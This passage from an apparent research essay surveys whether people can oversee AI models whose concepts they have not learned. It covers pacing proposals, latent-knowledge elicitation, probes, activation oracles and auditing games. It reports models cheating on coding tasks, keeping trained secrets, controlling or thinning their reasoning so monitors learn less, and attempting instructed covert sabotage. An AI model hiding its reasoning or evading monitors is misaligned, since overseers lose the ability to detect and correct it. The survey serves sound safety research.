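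The assumption that people need all n concepts is easier to relax. If only 10 of the 30 matter for safety, the same team can keep up with a new generation every two months. But the team first has to find those 10, and people can't always judge whether a concept is dangerous before they understand it. Suppose a generation brings 300 unfamiliar features, and checking whether a feature matters takes a tenth as long as learning it. Checking alone would then take the team six months, as long as learning 30 concepts.

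Some concepts will also drop out of use. If each new generation made a fifth of the existing backlog obsolete, a backlog that would otherwise grow by 10 concepts per generation would level off at about 50. Interpreters would then stay about ten months behind, which might be acceptable for a model that suggests recipes but probably not for one that designs its own successor.

### Slowing down

T is partly a choice. Deliberately slowing AI development is now called pacing, and leaders of competing AI companies have begun to propose ways to do it.

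OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He reports that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as systems grow more capable. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. *An Alien Mind* came out three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

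In November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers would commit not to go below a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Of all the pacing proposals, this comes closest to enforcing n ≤ rT, because T would lengthen until people caught up. It would need a milestone for understanding, which could be based on the months of study still outstanding.

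Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight and is keen to work on shared measures, but sees drawbacks in a limit on perplexity. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage when a model learns by trial and error.

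Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would give them time to find better training methods.

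This objection may be weaker for interpreters than for safety in general. Minder and colleagues found almost no new features in a small model after reasoning training. If most new concepts come from pretraining, a perplexity limit could slow how quickly they appear even while capability keeps rising. But AlphaZero developed its unfamiliar concepts entirely by trial and error.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal but think other kinds of pacing would work better. They warn that companies could game the measure, since a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Companies could also save up better training methods during the slowdown and use them all at once when it ended. Interpreters would have had time to clear their backlog, but would then face many new concepts at once, which they couldn't have studied in advance because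 the models didn't exist. Even so, the slowdown would have given people more calendar time, which is the only thing that helps with a long chain of concepts.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes that companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei prefers this to a full pause, which the essay calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic will start with a wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

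In the example with a generation every four months, an extra 60 days between generations would be just enough for interpreters to keep up. With an extra 14 days, the backlog would still grow by about eight concepts per generation instead of ten. Either wait would delay the next generation by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait applied to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Interpreters who learn five concepts a month could learn only about ten in that time. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay full automation by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff. Anthropic has also postponed a pretraining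 run by six weeks, which Lifland expects to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the delay may be slightly longer.

Other proposals would slow research more directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a company that cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%. This could help interpreters by reducing n/T and by freeing computing power for their own tools.

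Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that countries would probably have to slow down together. Anthropic similarly wrote in its June essay that a pause would require several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

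Some critics doubt this. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that it wasn't "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up is consistent with that suspicion, but also with Anthropic wanting a joint slowdown and being unwilling to stop alone.

Anthropic argues against stopping alone because, although one company could do it immediately, this would mostly change which company is in front. The pausing company also couldn't wait long without losing its lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use, enough for about five concepts in the example. A longer pause would let its interpreters finish studying its own models, but the most capable model would by then belong to a competitor that might not let them study its internals.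 Their work would be useful only to the extent that the competitor's model used the same concepts.

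## Can people oversee a model without learning its new concepts?

Interpreter lag matters only for concepts that people need to learn, and they may need very few. A hospital manager can ask a surgeon whether an operation went well without learning surgery. Much of what overseers want to know about a model is just as ordinary, such as whether it is lying, broke a rule or is hiding a mistake. If people could trust the answers to these questions, they wouldn't need to learn the model's unfamiliar concepts, and interpreter lag would do little harm.

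This is the strongest reply to the worry, but its weakness is that it relies on trust. The manager can also visit the patient and look up the surgeon's record, and someone overseeing a model needs some substitute for those checks. Researchers have tried training models to report what they know, reading models' written reasoning, and measuring particular properties of their internal activity.

### A diamond in a vault

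In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by running a building full of sensors and machinery. Its plans are often too complicated for people to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed plan to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for plans they would approve.

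A plan could pass this test by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera, because the footage would still look fine. But to forecast that footage correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal activity. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report facts like this.

People need a truthful answer to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They don't need to know how the tampering worked, which might involve concepts they haven't learned.

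The obvious method is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal activity. People train the reporter on questions whose answers they are sure of, for instance because a weak AI is running the vault and its tampering with the camera is easy to spot. A reporter that answers these easy questions truthfully might also answer hard ones truthfully.

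Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't distinguish. Suppose the predictor represents what is at each point in space, while people think in categories such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag". A direct translator finds the point where the predictor places the diamond and reports which category that point falls under. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage.

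Both reporters answer every training question correctly, because nothing in those cases fooled the people who supplied the answers. They therefore get the same score, and training doesn't favour the direct translator. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the overseer needs help. If the training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and scores higher than the direct translator.

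The Alignment Research Center, where the idea originated, offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes one family of proposals. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same, so training could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could earn that reward by adding random variation to its answers.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose an evaluator gives perfect feedback during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. Suppose also that the training method doesn't favor any of the models that perform equally well in training. The method may then produce a model that gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a model can learn the pattern of those mistakes,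 every fully capable model will give the evaluator's answers.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often training goes wrong. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internals as well as its answers. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, so the theorem covers the easier case, in which the model has no alien concepts. They ask what would count as an honest answer if a question referred to something with no counterpart in the model's picture of the world.

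### What experiments have recovered

Experiments have gone better than the theory might suggest. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the models accepted a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on the models' internal activity using only Alice's questions, and tested whether the probes could find the right answers to Bob's.

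They scored each probe by how often it would rank a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap the probe closed:

share of gap closed = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained to copy Bob's mistakes, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt. The best method closed 89% of the gap. It closed 75% in a harder test, with training on Alice's easiest questions and testing on Bob's hardest. The floor in that test was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87, so the probe scored about 0.79 and would still rank about one pair in five wrongly.

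The models therefore still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. But they were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the researchers had added the mistakes with a light round of extra training that may have left the original knowledge in place. The hard questions also had to be ones people could answer, or nobody could have scored the probes.

Sometimes overseers don't need to look inside the model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In every setting tested, the most effective way to uncover the secret was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let the model continue. However, each secret was a fact that people could easily understand.

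*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different way to avoid the human simulator. During training, the model learns to give answers that evaluators of varying quality would approve. After training, people ask it for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. All its training examples come from worse evaluators, so it would have to infer from them what an ideal one would know.

### Reading the model's reasoning

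Overseers can also read a model's chain of thought, or have another model read it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, to catch it cheating on coding tasks. Reading the reasoning can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone.

Pachocki explains why the reasoning can be so informative. Much of a reasoning model's ability comes from the text it writes to itself. If training scores only the result, the model gains nothing directly by hiding a bad intention in that text. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid later pressure to make the reasoning look good.

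A chain of thought helps people understand a model's intentions more than its alien concepts. A model might write that one design "looks stronger" and choose it because of a pattern nobody has a name for. A reader could tell that the model was trying to do the task honestly, but not why the design was better. Knowing the model's intentions would be enough for many kinds of oversight.

Reading a model's reasoning was never a complete safeguard. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommended more work on this kind of monitoring but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold. One is that the model needs written reasoning for complex tasks, because otherwise it can do the important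 thinking elsewhere.

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it. They can also do much more than before without writing out any reasoning.

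Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) support this. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. In an earlier article, OpenAI had treated models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for safety.

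OpenAI also measured how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning when nobody had told the model to hide anything. It used tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), which check, for example, whether a monitor can tell that a hint changed a model's answer. The score rewards a monitor for both catching real cases and avoiding false alarms. Astra's reasoning was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths.

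Most of the drop came from Astra writing less, and much of the gap closed when its reasoning was longer. But in one test, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion. The reasoning was long and in plain English, but a reader would have found nothing suspicious in it.

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) found a similar effect in a modified version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b that can control its reasoning more closely. This version revealed less than the original even when nobody asked it to hide anything. It apparently completed side tasks without mentioning them, and shorter reasoning didn't fully explain the difference. Greater control may therefore make reasoning less useful to a monitor even if the model isn't planning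 to deceive anyone.

The system card also has more reassuring results. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in secret, it almost never escaped a specialised monitor that could see its actions and reasoning, though OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give such cases its highest priority. OpenAI also says that Astra respects security restrictions more often than its predecessor, so monitoring may have less to catch.

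According to the system card, tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Anthropic's interpretability team has seen a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2. If this trend continues, overseers will need to get more of their answers from inside the network.

### Detecting a property without explaining it

A probe can sometimes supply such an answer. To build one for lying, researchers collect statements that they know the model represents as true or false, and record the model's internal activity for each. If a is the list of neuron values and w is a list of weights, a typical probe calculates

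probability of a lie = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b)),

where b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels. The researchers can then apply the formula to new activity. They don't need to know how the model decides to lie or which other concepts it uses, only which examples are lies.

Nanda and colleagues make the general case for modest aims like this. In their pragmatic approach to interpretability, researchers choose a concrete safety problem, find a way to measure progress on it and try simple methods first. They can test a lie detector against known lies, but they have no comparable test for whether they have understood a whole network.

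Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose a probe and a human reviewer each miss a fifth of a model's lies. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only one lie in 25. If the probe has learned to predict what a reviewer would believe, it will miss the same lies as the reviewer and add nothing.

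A probe can have the same ambiguity as the vault. With Alice in the prompt, the right answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. In the models' middle layers, probes usually followed the right answer even when Bob's name appeared. In later layers, what they followed was less predictable. When the researchers fitted two methods that look for a true–false direction largely without labels on Alice's easy questions, the methods closed only 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones.

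A detector's performance on unfamiliar inputs also depends on the task. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studied models that reason in internal states instead of words, and tested whether monitors could detect when a model had relied on a hint. The monitors' performance largely held up on unfamiliar maths problems but fell on unfamiliar question-answering tasks.

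These tests change the difficulty or type of question, but the questions still use concepts people have. If a model made a claim about a concept people don't have, researchers couldn't label the claim true or false, so they couldn't check whether the probe still worked. They would have to assume that lying looks much the same inside the model whatever the lie is about.

Anomaly detection avoids some of this because it doesn't require identifying what is wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies it to the vault example by looking for cases where something unusual leads the predictor to predict that the diamond will be visible. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple version, measuring how far the probes' outputs on new questions fell from their usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions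 with a score of 0.95, without using any examples of bad behaviour.

An alarm like this could warn people about a problem that nobody has a word for. It could also go off whenever a model used a new concept for a good reason. Mallen and colleagues note that it may be hard to choose a threshold when the trusted examples are all easy, because honest answers to hard questions may look unusual too. Someone would have to investigate each alarm, and might then need to learn the concept.

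### When old words don't fit

All these methods assume that a word such as "lying" or "safe" refers to something in the model. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt this. They assume that people and machines divide the world up differently, even where their concepts seem to match. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the machine's concept its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways researchers haven't found yet.

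The same warning applies to a probe for honesty. It can score well on every example people have labelled and still track a category that differs from theirs on other examples. A new name wouldn't fix this, but it might make researchers less likely to assume they already know what the probe detects.

They also answer the objection that a long enough description in ordinary English can explain any concept. They accept that this may be possible, but argue that it would be too clumsy for everyday use. People can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" from the word "house", which would be hard if they had to describe a house every time. Accepting that long descriptions may work weakens the claim in their title, because it suggests that existing words can do the job, though slowly and awkwardly. An overseer who needs a concept only occasionally might manage with the long description.

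Giving a concept a name doesn't make people understand it either. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that a useful new word should refer to something just beyond what people already understand, as AlphaZero's ideas were for the chess champions. They also say that nobody yet understands the general concept behind "move 37", as Go players call the most famous move of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol.

### Teaching a model a new word

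In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a method. A language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network processes. The researchers added an invented word to Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and copied the word's initial embedding from an unrelated word. They then added "Give me a ___ answer" to ordinary questions, with the invented word in the gap. Each question came with one reply that showed the concept and one that didn't.

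Training adjusted only the invented word's embedding to make the first kind of reply more likely. The rest of the model stayed frozen, so the model had to interpret the new word using what it had already learned. The researchers could then ask it what the word meant, for example by requesting synonyms.

A model's description of its own concept could be wrong or invented, so the researchers checked it with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The table shows how much of the difference between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples each version reproduced.

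| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training examples. The model's ordinary answers averaged 787 words and the short training examples 90, so the 105% for short answers means a length of about 55 words. On average, the long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, while single synonyms did much worse.

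A good score doesn't mean people can understand the description. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack", which looked like a mistake. But asking Gemma for "a lack answer" shortened its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

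The description for wrong answers included instructions to reply with random strings of characters or a single random word. These made the model's answers more wrong than the training examples, so the description scored 127%, but a person who read it would get a strange idea of what a wrong answer is. Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description has the right sort of effect on a model, and a description can pass without fitting the concept closely.

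The long descriptions were also partly the work of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemma answered a twelve-question survey about each word, and Gemini turned the answers into one prompt. For the word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the researchers suspect that Gemini may have inferred the effect from the many uses of "like" in the answers rather than from an explanation in them.

All seven concepts in the table are familiar to people, so the descriptions were easy to judge. The researchers also trained a word for something closer to an alien concept, namely answers that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. This shows that a model can learn to use such a concept from a single embedding, but the experiment didn't test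 whether a person could learn it.

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's summary of the project, says nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned. Describing a concept may be harder when it doesn't show up in word choice. A natural next test would be to train a new word on passages that activate an unexplained feature and ask the model to describe what the word means. People would then have to sort new passages using the description, because plug-in evaluation tests only the model's understanding.

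### Which questions need new concepts

Some questions need no new concepts, because people would recognise the right answer if they had the facts. Examples include whether the diamond is still there, whether a hint changed the model's answer and whether an agent copied files without permission. New models may still need new probes and tests for these questions, but then only the tools lag. Christiano and colleagues argue that even very narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a powerful AI.

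Questions about whether something is safe or fair are harder, because people may have to apply these familiar words to new cases. Suppose a model says that a change to its successor's training is safe, and a reliable probe shows that it isn't lying. The overseer then knows that the change fits the model's concept of safety. If that concept leaves out something people care about, the answer is honest but misleading. People can check whether the model's concept differs from theirs in cases they understand, but they would miss a difference that appears only in unfamiliar cases.

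People need the new concept to explain why a plan works, to predict for themselves when it will fail, or to improve on it. A chess player can accept AlphaZero's evaluation that White is winning without knowing why. But the player has to learn the concept or consult the program again to decide whether the same idea would work in a slightly different position.

Overseers may also fail to ask about a danger they have no concept for. A town official in 1840 could have asked whether a well's water looked, smelled and tasted clean, and received three truthful answers, without learning that bacteria in it could kill people. The official could instead have asked whether people who drank the water would fall ill, which needs no germ theory. Questions about outcomes people already care about are therefore the best protection against dangers they have no concept for. But the official would have had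 to ask again for every well, and could have discovered a wrong answer only when people fell ill.

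## How much of the interpreter's work can AI do?

When people do need a model's new concepts, AI can help by labelling the model's features, reading what it represents at a particular moment, investigating it for hidden flaws, and teaching people what it has learned. In each case, an explainer model interprets the subject model that people want to understand. Researchers have tested AI far less on teaching than on the other three, although only teaching is meant to end with a person knowing the concept.

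### Labelling features

Most automated labelling still follows a procedure that OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced in May 2023. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on each word of a passage. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity, so a perfect description scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

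OpenAI labelled all 307,200 of GPT-2's neurons this way. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. The vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little of the causal effect the descriptions implied.

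Researchers have since moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, and have made the loop much cheaper to run. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) showed an open model 40 short passages that activated each feature. The model described one feature, which was active on "return", "retreat" and "circle back", as words for movement or change, often a reversal. A second model then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. This test, called detection, takes less compute than predicting the activity on every word.

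At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, writing descriptions for a million features costs $200. Scoring the descriptions can cost much more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 features, including $45 for scoring. For the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, descriptions alone would cost $6,000 at the first price, while descriptions and scores would cost about $2.8 million at the second. Even the higher figure is small next to the cost of training a frontier model, so cost no longer prevents the labs that train these models from labelling every feature they find.

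Label quality is a bigger problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested labels for a small model's features on four collections of text. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the collections. Average detection scores were between 0.66 and 0.69, which means the scorer would rank a passage that activates the feature above one that doesn't about two times in three.

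The scores behind these averages are noisy. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a different random sample of passages from the same collection, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. This makes alien concepts harder to find, because the obvious method is to label every feature and then study those with the worst scores. A feature may score badly because nobody has a word for it, or because the sample was unlucky. Averaging over many samples would help to separate the two, but it would require more scoring.

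The explainer model can also do better if it tests and revises its descriptions, as a researcher would. OpenAI raised its descriptions' scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples, check the neuron's activity on them and revise the description. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that tests several competing descriptions of a feature over many rounds.

Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their triggers. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a model write words related to reputation but has no simple trigger in the text the model reads. To describe the trigger, an explainer has to approximate everything the subject model computes before the feature becomes active, which gets harder as subject models improve. The effect may stay simple, so people could know what an alien feature does to a model's answers long before they understand when it becomes active.

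### Reading a model's activity

A label describes a feature in general, but an overseer often wants to know what a model represents at a particular point in a conversation. In 2024, Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA, in which a language model takes another model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on a wider range of questions.

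An activation oracle starts as a copy of the subject model. Researchers run the subject model on some text and record a list of neuron values, v, from one of its layers. They then give the oracle a question that contains a placeholder, such as "? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add v to the oracle's own activity h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The bars stand for the length of a vector. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes the two equally long, wherever v came from. The oracle then processes the altered activity as if it were part of the question and writes an answer.

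Training used about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to identify the hidden instructions the subject model was following. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about the subject's text or predicted up to 20 word fragments just before or after the recorded activity. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

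*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes attempts to correct several problems with these oracles. They invent details, and they give answers too vague to be wrong. They can also infer from the activity roughly what text the subject model was reading, then answer from that text. Researchers call this text inversion, and an overseer learns nothing from it that they couldn't learn by reading the text.

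To discourage text inversion, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut chains of thought in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the model's activity at that point. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a new set of tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where chance is 0, and its score for avoiding invented details rose from 69% to 85%. The researchers say that oracles still invent things frequently, and that in many settings people could learn as much by reading the chain of thought.

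The oracle's answers are more reliable when it gives the same one repeatedly. On a test where it had to name a secret word, it was right 47% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues took ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, it was right in 94% of those cases, but they made up only 19% of the total. An overseer could use an oracle like this to find some facts with fair confidence, but not to show that there was nothing else to find.

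Training an oracle on questions requires answers that somebody already knows, which is a serious limitation for alien concepts. Natural language autoencoders avoid it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two networks together: a verbaliser V, which turns the subject model's activity h into a description in English, and a reconstructor R, which turns the description back into activity. Training adjusts both to make the average of

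‖h − R(V(h))‖²

as small as possible. This is the squared distance between the original activity and the rebuilt version. A description earns a good score if it contains enough information to rebuild the activity, whether or not anyone knows what the right description would be.

The two networks first learned from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, after which they could account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the subject model's activity. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. The remaining variation may include concepts that are hard to put into English, though some of it may be unimportant detail.

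One experiment shows that the descriptions can capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot, and the description of its activity at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to work out how the activity should change. When they made that change in the model, it rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time.

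The descriptions also contain false details, and training doesn't require them to rule out similar but wrong accounts. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found that the descriptions matched the right activity better than descriptions from other conversations did in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed only by a single false claim, the true description was the better match only 60% of the time. An autoencoder is therefore better at suggesting what a model might be thinking about than at settling a precise question.

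Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to reduce such errors by splitting the work between two models. One reconstructs the text that produced the activity, and the other answers questions using only that reconstruction, which people can inspect. This method recovered the gist of the text up to 17 percentage points more often than the best earlier method. But because it works by reconstructing text, it is best at showing what a model has read, which overseers usually already know.

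Each verbaliser is also trained for one subject model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests one, unchanged, on a copy of its subject model given extra training to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text, so an auditor looking for recurring words would probably notice it. Training a new verbaliser for every such copy would cost more than the audit. A new model generation does need a new verbaliser, so verbalisers can lag too.

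Explainer models may eventually need fewer specialized tools. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes a paper by Takehi and colleagues, who found that GPT-6 Astra can interpret and modify a network from its raw weights, listed as numbers in the prompt. Any network that fits in a prompt is tiny compared with a language model, so it isn't clear how large a network this will work for.

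### Investigating hidden flaws

Auditing combines these tools in a longer search. In 2025 Marks and colleagues introduced auditing games for language models, a larger version of the exercise in which Olah's team hid a fault in an image classifier. One group trains a model to have a flaw that ordinary questioning doesn't reveal, and auditors try to find it. Because the first group knows what the flaw is, it can score the auditors, whether they are people or AI agents.

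Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. In the secret-word models, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the network. In models that followed a hidden instruction that arrived in code, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. The earlier methods used several steps that people had tuned by hand for each task, whereas the oracle needed one question. However, on one of the three types of secret, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

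Oracles also helped researchers find out what extra training had done to a model. The researchers ran the original and altered models on the same harmless prompt, subtracted one model's activity from the other's, and gave the oracle the difference. In one case, the oracle detected that the altered model had learned to give risky financial advice, although the prompt had nothing to do with money. The oracle's results matched those of an earlier tool that people had to tune with about 100 trial runs per task.

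Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents the most demanding target, a model that Marks and colleagues had deliberately misaligned. The agents had to carry out the whole investigation and explain the cause of the misbehaviour. Those with a natural language autoencoder found the cause more often than those with other tools. Agents in earlier work had needed the data that caused the flaw, but agents with the autoencoder could sometimes succeed without it.

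These games are probably easier than a real audit in one respect, because a short burst of training on a single flaw can leave obvious traces in a model's activity. The developers of the secret-word models used ordinary conversations for 90% of the training data to make these traces fainter. The choice of flaws is harder to correct for. People planted the flaws and can already describe them, so overseers will immediately understand a secret word that an agent finds. Researchers could make a game closer to interpreter lag by planting in a model one of AlphaZero's chess concepts, which only a handful of players have studied, and asking auditors to explain what had changed in the model's play.

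AI tools have also helped in real audits. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt in English. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, long before it wrote anything in Russian. That led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to examine the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English and paired with replies in the original language. People could confirm this explanation because it involved no unfamiliar concepts.

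The same audit looked for cases where Claude represented a conversation as a test but didn't write this down. Nobody can check such a finding directly, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often after they made a test more realistic. Both were true, which is good evidence for the overall pattern but not for any single case.

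### Teaching people

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose using the model as a teacher. In agentic interpretability, a person and a model have a long conversation in which the model offers help without waiting for the right question. The model works out what the person knows and has misunderstood, and uses this to decide what to explain next. This should help the person understand the model better.

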